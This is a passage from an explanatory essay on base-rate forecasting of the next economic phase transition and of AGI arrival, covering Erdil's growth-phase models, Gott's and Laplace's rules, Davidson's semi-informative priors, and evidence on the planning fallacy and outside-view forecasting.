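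*The Lindy Effect*, a web essay on survival models, gives the general rule that surviving for a further time t changes Gamma(α, β) into Gamma(α, β + t). β grows with elapsed time, while α changes only when a phase ends. Counting the industrial phase as finished makes the opposite mistake, because it raises α too early. It gives Gamma(3, 26.4), with a 20% chance of a transition within two doublings and again a median of about seven. Erdil's simulated 14% shows that he made neither mistake.

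### A heavier tail

Erdil also tried a distribution that allows for much longer phases. He assumed that D + 1 follows a Pareto distribution, so the probability that a phase lasts more than D doublings is (D + 1)^(−α), where α is unknown. The method barely changes, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponentially distributed. Each phase now counts as ln(D + 1), which is 2.29 for foraging, 2.14 for farming and 2.40 for industry so far. The total is 6.83, so α follows Gamma(2, 6.83), and

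P(no transition in the next t doublings) = (6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + t)/11)))²

In this version, the chance of a transition within two doublings drops to about 5%, and the median wait becomes 175 further doublings, or more than 4,000 years at 3% growth. The hazard after D doublings is α/(D + 1), so it falls as a phase gets older. An economy that has doubled ten times is much less likely to change phase during its next doubling than one that has doubled once.

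Erdil included the Pareto version to show how much the choice of model matters, but he relied on the exponential one because a count of doublings is already a logarithm. A heavy tail might be harmless for a quantity such as income, but it becomes absurd when each extra unit doubles the world economy. The Pareto formula gives about a 25% chance that the industrial phase lasts for at least 9,000 more doublings, which would multiply world product by a number 2,710 digits long. Erdil asked how confident anyone could be that 9,000 doublings are "even physically possible at all".

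Even far fewer doublings than that look impossible. The essay *The future of growth* quotes Hanson's example of an economy that doubles every fifteen years for ten thousand years. It would double 667 times and grow by a factor of about 10²⁰⁰. The Pareto version gives a 39% chance that the present phase lasts at least another 667 doublings, and the exponential version gives about 0.1%.

Physical limits rule out most of the Pareto tail, but it is less clear which outcomes should receive that probability. If the industrial phase must give way to a faster one within another 175 doublings, the chance of a transition within two doublings doubles from 4.7% to 9.4%, which is still below the exponential figure. But growth that reaches a physical limit slows down or stops. If the long phases in the tail end in stagnation, they still contain no transition, and the chance within two doublings stays at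 4.7%. Physical limits therefore show that the Pareto version is a poor description of how long growth can last, but they are weaker evidence that a transition will come soon.

A better reason to reject the Pareto version may be that its hazard falls as the economy grows. Nobody has explained why a larger economy should be less likely to move to a new way of growing, and Hanson's account of how new phases start suggests it should be more likely.

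Past phases may also depart from a constant hazard in the opposite direction, by being more regular than it implies. Two lengths drawn from the same exponential distribution would be as close together as 8.9 and 7.5 only about 9% of the time. If phases are more regular, the hazard rises with the age of the phase. Hanson leaned this way in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), writing that if the number of doublings is similar in each era, the next transition seems "already overdue". Erdil tried a gamma distribution for the length of a phase, which can represent either a rising or a falling hazard. It gave somewhat later dates than the exponential, though the difference was not large.

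### Years, doublings, people or output

All these forecasts measure the length of a phase in doublings. The same method can use any other clock, but the answers are very different. The table gives the length of each phase on four clocks and the resulting chance of a transition in the next hundred years. The percentages are rough arithmetic, mostly from Hanson's figures, and assume 3% growth and a population of ten billion. None of them comes from Hanson or Erdil.

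| Clock | Foraging | Farming | Industry so far | Next 100 years | Chance of a transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2 million | 6,900 | 200 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Doublings of world product | 8.9 | 7.5 | 10 | 4.3 | 26% |
| Years of human life | 1.3 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 1 trillion | 46% |
| Output, in years of subsistence income | 1.3 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 7 trillion | 123 trillion | over 99% |

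The foraging entries show how the last two rows are calculated. IEEE Spectrum gives Hanson's estimate that the number of foragers grew from about 10,000 to 4 million in 2 million years. With steady exponential growth, the average population was about 670,000, which gives a total of 1.3 trillion years of human life. Foragers and farmers lived near subsistence, so their output and years of life are roughly the same number. The two numbers diverge in the industrial phase because the average income today is about twenty times subsistence.

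We can test a clock against the past by using only the earlier phases to predict later ones. Someone who had seen only the foraging phase and used the calendar as a clock would have given farming a 0.3% chance of ending within 6,900 years. Farming did end within that time, which is strong evidence against a constant hazard per year. The evidence is weaker if foraging began only around 200,000 BC, which raises the 0.3% to 3.4%. Even then, using the calendar as a clock implies just a 0.1% chance of a transition in the next century.

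The output clock fits the industrial phase poorly. Foraging and farming each ended after producing about a trillion years' worth of subsistence income, but industry has now produced about seven trillion without a transition. A forecast based on the first two phases would have given that a 6% chance. On this clock, a transition in the next century is nearly certain, because world product is now so large that a single doubling produces as much as all of the industrial phase so far. Assuming a much lower hazard could reduce that chance to 26%, but farming would then have had only a 0.3% chance of arriving as early as it did. The chance of both transitions coming as early as they did would be about 1 in 70,000.

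Measuring phases in doublings passes both tests. After foraging, a forecaster counting doublings would have given farming a 46% chance of ending within 7.5 doublings, and later industry a 39% chance of lasting at least ten. Measuring phases in years of human life also passes, with corresponding chances of 41% and 62%. Hanson notes in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, that roughly similar numbers of humans have lived in each era, but he bases his forecast on doublings. Counting lives would put the next transition sooner, and sooner still if the foraging phase was short. If foraging started in 200,000 BC, counting lives gives about a 60% chance of a transition in the next century.

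These tests are less independent than they look. Hanson chose to measure phases in doublings after seeing that the earlier phases lasted similar numbers of them, so it is unsurprising that the tests pass. With three phases and several possible ways to measure their length, a forecaster could well find one that fits by luck.

Measuring time in doublings of the economy also makes the forecast date of the next transition depend on how fast the economy grows. Roodman describes a reasonable inside view in which world growth slows to 2.5% a year or less this century, as population levels off and poorer countries catch up. At 2.5% growth, the chance of a transition in the next hundred years is 22% instead of 26%. At 1% it is 10%, and if growth stops it is zero, however much research people do.

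### Why growth might set the clock

Some theory supports tying the hazard to growth. Hanson's account has two versions, in which a new phase requires either an economy of a certain scale or just enough attempts to find it. Under both, a forecaster should track the size of the economy rather than the number of years that have passed.

Neither version makes the hazard constant per doubling. If attempts are proportional to output, the hazard is constant per unit of output, which is the clock in the last row of the table. Each doubling then produces about twice as many attempts as the one before, so the hazard per doubling also doubles, staying negligible for a long time and then rising steeply. This is why Hanson says that even the version that includes chance predicts a transition at roughly a predetermined scale.

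The hazard per doubling stays constant only if something cancels the growing number of attempts. New ways of growing might become harder to find in proportion to the size of the economy, so that an economy twice as large needs twice as many attempts for the same chance of success. Hanson describes a similar balance for ordinary innovation in his IEEE Spectrum article. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. He does not extend the argument to the rare innovations that start a new phase, but it might apply to them.

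A second argument starts from ignorance about the threshold. Suppose a new phase becomes possible at some definite scale, and a forecaster thinks that scale is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. Each doubling is then as likely as any other to cross the threshold. This is close to Erdil's assumption, except that the hazard rises slowly as doublings pass without a transition, because fewer possible thresholds remain. Hanson's reasoning therefore gives fairly good support to measuring time by growth, but much weaker support to counting it in doublings.

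### Why a longer wait means a later forecast

Under the formula, each doubling that passes without a transition adds about 0.4 doublings to the median remaining wait, which can look odd. When the industrial phase began, the median forecast for its length was 6.8 doublings. After ten doublings without a transition, the median is 10.9 *further* doublings, and after twenty it would be 15.1.

This is an example of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. The effect can arise because the hazard falls over time, as it might for a book that becomes a classic. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that it also arises when the hazard is constant but its size is unknown, as it was for the traveller at the bus stop.

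Ord distinguishes a version of the effect in which the average remaining life equals the age so far from one in which the median does. Both cannot hold for the same distribution. Erdil's model satisfies the first if "age" means all the doublings on record, not only those of the present phase. The average remaining wait is 26.4 doublings, exactly the total observed so far, while the median is 10.9. The average is higher because there is a small chance that the hazard is very low, which would make the wait very long.

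Ord warns that averages of this kind can depend almost entirely on durations far longer than any in the data, and that some new phenomenon could cut those durations off. Physical limits are the kind of cut-off he has in mind. Medians are safer for this reason. His warning applies most strongly to distributions like Erdil's Pareto version, whose average is infinite.

He also shows that the effect persists if the hazard rises as a power of time, such as the square or the cube, but disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. If attempts are proportional to output, as Hanson suggests, the hazard doubles with every doubling of the economy, so further doublings without a transition would not keep pushing the next one away.

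The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar forecast with even less information. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old, and assumed that he had arrived at a random moment in its life. This gave a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence, and so that it would last between a third of its current age and three times that age, or 2.7 to 24 more years. It fell twenty years later. When Gott published the method in 1993, he applied it to the 44 plays then running on Broadway. By 2016, according to Ord, 42 of them had closed, all within the 95% ranges Gott had given.

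Gott also gave a Bayesian argument for the method. Someone who knows nothing about how long a thing will last can treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, which means a prior density proportional to 1/T for a total lifespan T. The chance of observing it at its present age is also proportional to 1/T, because a longer life contains more moments when it could be observed. Multiplying the two gives a posterior density proportional to 1/T², so the probability of surviving to twice the present age is one half.

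For an industrial phase that has lasted ten doublings, Gott's rule gives a median of ten further doublings and a 17% chance of a transition within two. Erdil's model gives a median of 10.9 and a 14% chance. Gott's rule ignores the foraging and farming phases, and its results are still close to those of Erdil's model, so the earlier phases hardly affect the forecast. They are useful mainly because they suggest that doublings are a sensible unit for measuring the length of a phase.

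Agreement with Gott's rule is little reassurance. Ord points out that the rule is always well calibrated in one sense, even for human lives, where the Lindy effect does not hold. If somebody guessed, in every year of every person's life, that the person would live as long again, half the guesses would be too high and half too low. Yet nearly all would be inaccurate, since they would give a five-year-old another five years and an eighty-year-old another eighty. The rule also assumes a random moment of observation, but people often ask when the next economic transition will come because some technology is improving quickly.

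### Are two cases enough?

Another reader of Erdil's essay objected that he had only two transitions. The reader argued that calling them phase changes encourages people to imagine a single process with regular stages, when farming and industry may have had little to do with each other, and that people would be less quick to extrapolate if they were called "epochs" or "periods". The reader also asked what the model predicted for the seventh transition, and why two data points should count for more than futurist Ray Kurzweil's technology trends, each of which has dozens.

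Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant, and that his essay alone did not justify talk of phases. But he thought that if we can't assume a regular series of transitions, then for similar reasons we can't assume that the present growth rate will last forever. Anyone who forecasts the economy a century ahead needs some model, including those who expect nothing to change. Kurzweil's trends have more data, but they concern individual technologies, and extrapolating from those to the whole economy is uncertain. As for the seventh transition, Erdil accepted that the model would fail once growth ran into physical limits.

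Erdil also thought that the reference class might contain more than two transitions. The origin of life, the spread of animal forms in the Cambrian period and the emergence of general intelligence all looked abrupt to him, but he left them out because so little is known about when and how they happened. He admitted that such transitions need not resemble one another. His analogy, which supports the critic at least as much as it supports him, is aluminium vapour cooled almost to absolute zero. The vapour condenses, then freezes and finally becomes a superconductor, and this last change affects a different property of the metal from the first two.

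A small sample leaves λ very uncertain, as it did for the second traveller. With 90% probability, λ lies between 1.3% and 18% per doubling, but even at 18% the chance of a transition within two doublings is only 30%.

The choice of cases also makes little difference. Without foraging, the model has one finished phase of 7.5 doublings and gives a 10% chance of a transition within two doublings. If the growth of animal brains counts as a third finished phase, with Hanson's 16 doublings, the chance is 13% and the median is still 11 doublings. The number of cases is therefore a smaller problem than the critic feared. Doubt about whether farming and industry form one reference class is more damaging, because it applies to every clock.

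Erdil's percentages, like Hanson's sample dates, are based on the assumption that a faster phase is possible. If there is a 20% chance that it isn't, the 14% for the next two doublings becomes about 11%.

Erdil claims only that a forecast from any standard uninformative prior is better than declaring that the past offers no guidance and relying on the inside view alone. Even in 2022, he moved the model's output slightly towards earlier dates to get his own forecast. Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, recorded in 2025, describes him as expecting advanced AI in 2045 or later and as convinced that explosive growth will come. If the title is a fair summary and growth takes off soon after AGI, he by then saw a roughly even chance of takeoff within 30 years, compared with about 9% in his model.

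## Base rates from attempts to build a technology

Nobody invented farming or industry to speed up the world economy, but researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field of AI. Forecasters can therefore ask how long such deliberate efforts usually take to succeed.

Davidson (2021) gives the most detailed answer in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for Open Philanthropy. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who hears each year only how much effort is going into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036. This probability covers only AGI, so a forecast of the next phase transition would have to add the disputed lag between AGI and faster growth.

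### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown probability of rising every day, and that every value of this probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any sunrises are observed. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding one imaginary day with a sunrise and one without. Statisticians call these imaginary days virtual observations.

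To apply the rule to AI, treat each year as a trial and AGI as a success. By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed, so the chance of success in the next one was 1/66. The chance that the following 16 would all fail was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high, because the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. In 1956, it would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. People already knew then that ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. Updating on sixty-four years of failure removes only some of that initial optimism.

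The rule also gives different answers for trials of different lengths. Two-year trials give an 83% chance of success in the first decade, and one-month trials give 99%. The length matters less for a forecast made after decades of failure, and counting in months still gives a 20% chance of success by 2036.

### A version that works for any unit of time

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the problem with two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want to forecast the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 67% chance of no earthquake. The other treats it as ten one-year trials and finds 52%. Their forecasts differ because, by choosing different units of time, they unwittingly chose different priors.

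The solution is to drop trials and use the same model as Erdil's for growth phases, with a constant unknown rate λ and a prior proportional to 1/λ. That prior stays the same whether λ is a rate per month or per year. After S events in a period of length T, the chance of no event in a further period t is

(1 + t/T)^(−S)

With two transitions in 26.4 doublings, this is exactly Erdil's formula for the next phase transition.

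The formula breaks down when S is zero, as it is for AGI, because it then gives a 100% chance that nothing will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which makes the exponent −1. For AGI, the chance of no success by 2036 is then (1 + 16/64)^(−1), or 80%, so the forecast is again 20%. The LessWrong discussion *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* notes that Laplace's rule is close to Gott's argument, and in this version the two give the same result. The new formula doesn't depend on the choice of units, but it is still optimistic, as Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge. They warn against using it where success should take a long time and the record is still short.

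For consistency, they recommend adding the virtual success even when real ones have occurred. This hardly matters with a long record, but with only two transitions it would change the exponent in Erdil's formula from −2 to −3 and raise the chance of a phase transition within two doublings from 14% to 20%. The lower figure is better, because an imaginary event should not carry half as much weight as the two transitions in all of economic history.

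### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's assumption of a constant unknown chance of success but lets the forecaster choose a more sensible starting point. The most important choice is the first-trial probability, the chance of success assigned to the first unit of effort before any failure is seen. He writes it as 1/N. The forecaster also chooses the number of virtual successes, v, which determines how firmly to hold that initial estimate, as well as a starting date and a definition of a trial. After n failures, the estimated chance of success in the next trial is

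E(p) = 1/(N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1.

Suppose instead that N is 300, v is 1, and each year since 1956 is a trial. The estimate starts at 1/300 and falls to 1/364 after 64 failures. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2036 is then

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

so the chance of AGI is 4.2%, about a fifth of Laplace's figure. The long record of failure has done little to produce this low number. It reduced the annual chance by less than a fifth, because somebody who expects a project to take centuries learns little from 64 years without success. Davidson concludes that anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have started out believing that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

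The number of virtual successes, v, matters less. If the annual chance starts at 1/100, fifty years of failure reduce it to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson considers the first reduction much too large and the last too small, and prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1. With N at 300, increasing v from 0.5 to 1 raises the forecast for 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

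The starting date is debatable because AI research had no clear first trial. Philosophers were trying to reduce reasoning to symbols around 1650, and engineers built the first digital computers in the 1940s. One could also argue that nobody had a serious chance before about 2000, when a billion dollars first bought roughly as much computing power as a human brain may use. With N at 300, starting in 1650 gives 2.3% by 2036, and starting in 2000 gives 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives 0.2% if every year counts equally. Davidson instead weights the years by population, economic growth or technical progress, because an ancient year contained far less technical progress than a modern one. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern ones and the forecast is about 3%, so the lack of a clear beginning has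 a limited effect on the forecast.

A more serious weakness is that a calculation whose trials are calendar years counts failures but not progress. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten trials left before 2037. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% comes from the shorter time remaining, since the annual chance falls only from 1/364 to 1/370. The result would be the same whether AI had made no progress since 2020 or had come within a year of AGI.

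### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Because the result depends heavily on the first-trial probability, Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036 that each estimate implies as of the end of 2020, assuming one virtual success and a start in 1956. The percentages for 1/130 and 1/170 are calculated with his formula, and the others are figures he reports.

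| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
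| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

He lists 11 research efforts that achieved ambitious technological goals, taking a median of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median implies a first-trial probability of about 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out fields that failed or have not yet succeeded, and AGI may be harder than most of the goals on it. His cautious first-trial estimate of 1/300 allows for both problems by giving a new field a 25% chance of success within its first century. That 25% is a judgment, and it largely determines his final forecast.

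Davidson checks the method against the technologies that scientists were pursuing in 2020, because a method that gave every ambitious project a good chance would predict implausibly many world-changing inventions. He supposes that scientists are working on ten world-changing technologies and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years, so each has an average chance below 1/200 a year. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 after a century of failure, so his upper limit of 1/100 on the first-trial probability would suit projects that are about a hundred years old. He puts very little trust in the exact numbers.

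For transformative developments, Davidson assumes that history contains two, presumably farming and industry, and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technical progress. This gives about 1/130 a year at the modern pace. The figure is an upper limit for AGI because some other invention could be the next to transform society. He adds that history may contain no development as large as AGI would be, which would leave this class empty. Erdil's model of growth phases also uses two transitions and gives a 5% chance of another within 16 years at 3% growth. That is close to Davidson's 4.2%, but the agreement is weak evidence because he thinks others could reasonably choose first-trial probabilities at least three times higher or lower than his.

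The mathematical conjectures have the best data. AI Impacts examined how long notable conjectures, not selected for difficulty, had stayed open and found that an unsolved one has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. At that constant rate, half would still be open after about 118 years. Davidson considers this class the least informative, because proving a theorem is very different from building AGI, but the class he considers most relevant contains 11 hand-picked successes. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

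The conjectures also provide a test of Laplace's rule. *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs in practice* uses the rule to predict how many of a set of conjectures mathematicians will solve, with checks planned after three, five and ten years. A result outside the 99% interval would make the author more sceptical of using the rule in arbitrary fields. Davidson suggested testing his own method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but did not do so.

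### Counting research and computation

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. The simplest way to allow for this is to treat each researcher-year as a trial. Davidson rejects this method because, while the field grows exponentially, it concentrates most of the probability of success in a period of about twenty years. The output clock for growth phases has a similar problem.

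He prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, and justifies this with a model from the economist Charles Jones. The model gives the speed of technical progress as

dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ measures how far existing technology helps or hinders new discoveries. If φ is below 1, as the evidence on research productivity suggests, A is proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total of researcher-years so far. Each 1% increase in R therefore raises the level of technology by the same percentage. When φ is 0.5, for example, the rise is about 2%. If every such step has the same chance of leading to AGI, then so does every 1% increase in R.

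The first-trial probability of 1/300 was for a year of typical research. The American research workforce grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while AI publications suggest that the AI field has grown by about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years up to 2020 then count as 159 failed trials, and the 16 years up to 2036 add another 40 trials. The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. Estimates of the field's annual growth ranged from 3% to 21%, which would give a chance of between 3% and 11%.

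The figure is higher still when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train a single AI system. Davidson converts researcher-years to computation using an OpenAI analysis of image-recognition programs. Over seven years, better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He therefore assumes that one doubling of researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as five doublings of computation.

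The forecast then depends on how much computation people will buy. Davidson assumes that the price of computation falls a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036. The language model GPT-3, the largest system in 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

He also tries speculative comparisons with biology. In one, he assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, which he puts at 10²⁴ operations. In another, he uses the computation performed by animal nervous systems throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Averaging these approaches with the one based on researchers raises the central estimate for the computation clock to 15%. Part of the increase comes from starting the clock much later in some versions,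 so decades of failure with weak computers no longer count against AGI.

His spending assumptions imply that the computation used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5 a year from 2020 to 2036. Even the upper figure is a marked slowdown. He notes that spending on the largest runs grew more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018, which is over threefold a year. With his assumed fall in the price of computation, that pace of spending would increase computation about fourfold a year. If it continued for six years, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 4,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, already more than the 2,200-fold increase that his lower assumption allows by 2036.

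Faster growth in computation raises this clock's forecast in advance, because it means more trials before 2036, but lowers it once those trials have passed without AGI, because they then count as failures. Suppose computation grew fourfold a year up to 2026 and the largest run in 2036 still costs $100 billion. By the same method, the chance of AGI in the remaining ten years is about 5%, compared with about 8% if growth towards the same end point had been steady. The method counts the larger systems only as failures, even though they may be far more capable than GPT-3. Davidson acknowledges a related drawback in the researcher clock, which ignores the possibility that a field attracts more people because its earlier work went well.

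### The weighted forecast

Davidson gives each clock an initial weight, and also gives some weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then adjusts these weights for the failures so far, which shifts weight from clocks that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely to those that had not.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
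| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The adjustment also gives a reason to distrust high first-trial probabilities. If a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 years of unsuccessful research up to 2020 raise the chance of impossibility to only 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, they raise it to 67%, which is strangely high given that evidence.

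According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), Davidson's central forecast implies a 10% chance of AGI by about 2044 and a median date after 2100. The probability rises slowly because the forecaster grows more pessimistic with each failure, and because Davidson expects research and computation to grow more slowly after 2036. He also calculated that if nobody had built AGI by 2025, the chance of AGI by 2036 would drop from 8% to 4.6%.

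### Is research a series of trials?

AI researchers build on earlier work, so their chance of success isn't the same every year. AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objects that improving technology should make AGI more likely over time, whereas Laplace's rule makes it less likely with every failure.

In reply, Davidson built a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The annual chance of success is then very low in the early years, rises for some decades, and slowly declines. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at about 25%, so lowering the probability in the early years raises it in later ones. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which the achievements must come in a fixed order behaves similarly. After about fifty years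 of effort, its annual chance of success is within a factor of two of the original.

In Appendix 12, Davidson goes further and argues that the method doesn't need trials at all. A forecaster can treat it as a probability distribution over the total effort that AGI will require, and test whether a different shape would change the forecast. If the forecaster learned nothing from failure and kept the annual chance at 1/300, the forecast for 2036 would be 5.2%. If every year had the same probability of being the year of success, it would be 5.3%. Davidson expects other reasonable shapes to change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits the argument is not conclusive.

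He makes a good case that the shape of the distribution matters little, but his case assumes the forecaster knows nothing about how much work remains. His models with several achievements assume only that at least one was missing in 2020, so the forecaster can't rule out that only one was left. Elsewhere he shows how the forecast changes when the forecaster knows more. Suppose three independent achievements are still missing, and each has the 20% chance by 2036 that Laplace's rule would give it. The chance of getting all three is 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one were missing. Knowing how many achievements are missing can therefore change the forecast 25-fold, far more than any choice of distribution.

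### The missing evidence about progress

Davidson deliberately leaves out this kind of evidence. His imaginary forecaster has never seen an AI system and does not know how close current methods are to AGI. Davidson accepts that some people consider this the most important evidence, and offers his result as a starting point for them to adjust.

An appendix suggests how to adjust the probability for other evidence. In 2021, AI systems were still a long way from running a company or conducting scientific research, which was a reason to lower the probability for the next few years. Surveys of AI experts gave higher probabilities than his, so anyone who trusts them should raise it. Anyone convinced by his colleague Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computation that transformative AI would need should also raise it, but only slightly. Economic history could justify a change in either direction, since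 American income per person has grown steadily for 150 years, while models like Roodman's predict an acceleration.

Expert opinion has since moved further from his forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, reviews the survey evidence. In the latest large survey, from 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. For the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. A forecaster who updates on expert opinion has to decide which of these milestones is closer to AGI.

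The method is not very sensitive to such distinctions. A slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would probably leave the first-trial probability unchanged, because the reference classes are too vague to reflect the difference. Davidson concedes this but denies that the method would give every ambitious goal the same chance of success. For turning lead into gold, for example, the starting date would be much earlier, the initial probability of impossibility would be higher, and there would be hardly any current researchers.

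The method also works poorly when there is evidence of an end point. Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI needs more than 10²⁰ operations of computation and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. Davidson's distribution has a long tail, so it can leave only 10% of the probability beyond 10⁴⁰ by putting more than half below 10²³, only three orders of magnitude above the minimum. When the evidence of an end point is good, he recommends a different distribution, such as one that treats every order of magnitude between the two limits as equally likely.

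## How far reference classes and detailed forecasts can be trusted

Erdil's forecast from growth phases and Davidson's from research efforts both depend on a judgment about which past cases resemble the next transition. A detailed forecast depends instead on an account of how a technology will develop. To weigh the two approaches, a forecaster needs to know how reliable each has been. The best evidence comes from forecasts about essays, shopping and railways, and people have argued for two decades about whether it applies to a change in the growth rate of the world economy.

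### Evidence from ordinary projects

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar projects usually have. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the “Planning Fallacy”*, asked 37 psychology students how long they would take to finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average, but the average thesis took more than 55. Their average estimate for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could was 49 days, which was still too short.

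Planning a task in detail can make people more optimistic about when they will finish it. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment on Christmas shopping. One group planned exactly where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group was asked only for a date, and expected to finish four days before Christmas on average. Both groups finished about three days before. In a similar study, Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. They told the researchers that they had also finished earlier essays one day before the deadline, so they could have used their own experience to make a more accurate forecast.

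The same bias appears in large construction projects. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. On average, railways cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more, and the forecasts had not improved in seventy years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues suspected that promoters often understated costs on purpose, since honest forecasters should have learned from decades of errors. Whether or not the errors were deliberate, someone budgeting for a new railway could correct for them by adding 45% to the engineers' estimate, without knowing anything about the route.

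These corrections are small compared with the gap between the two views of economic growth. The theses took about 1.6 times as long as predicted, the railways cost 1.45 times as much, and Kahneman's curriculum team took about four times as long as it expected. Multiplying a ten-year forecast of a transition by these factors gives 15 to 40 years, whereas Erdil's model has a median of more than 250 years. Experience with late projects is a good reason to stretch a detailed forecast and to allow for complete failure, since some of the curriculum teams never finished, but it does not by itself justify replacing ten years with 250.

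Forecasting tournaments provide evidence about a wider range of questions, mostly in politics and economics. Chang, Chen, Mellers and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, studied a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They gave a random selection of forecasters less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for base rates. The trained forecasters' error scores were 6% to 11% lower than the untrained forecasters'. The training also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from base rates. Most of the questions were also short-term, with answers known within about a year.

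### The dispute over unprecedented change

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked the members of a futurist mailing list whether they were making the same mistake as Kahneman's team. He suggested that they might be overestimating technical change because they imagined how an innovation would be produced and ignored how long similar innovations had taken. He quoted a book review that repeats Kahneman and Lovallo's strong claim that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic if people apply the inside and outside views with equal intelligence and skill.

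Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that the method needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution. Kahneman's project met this condition because many teams had tried to do almost the same thing and an expert could report what had happened to them. No comparable set of cases existed for AI, so Yudkowsky concluded that "there *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive". He was just as dismissive of anyone who gave a numerical estimate of the date by other means.

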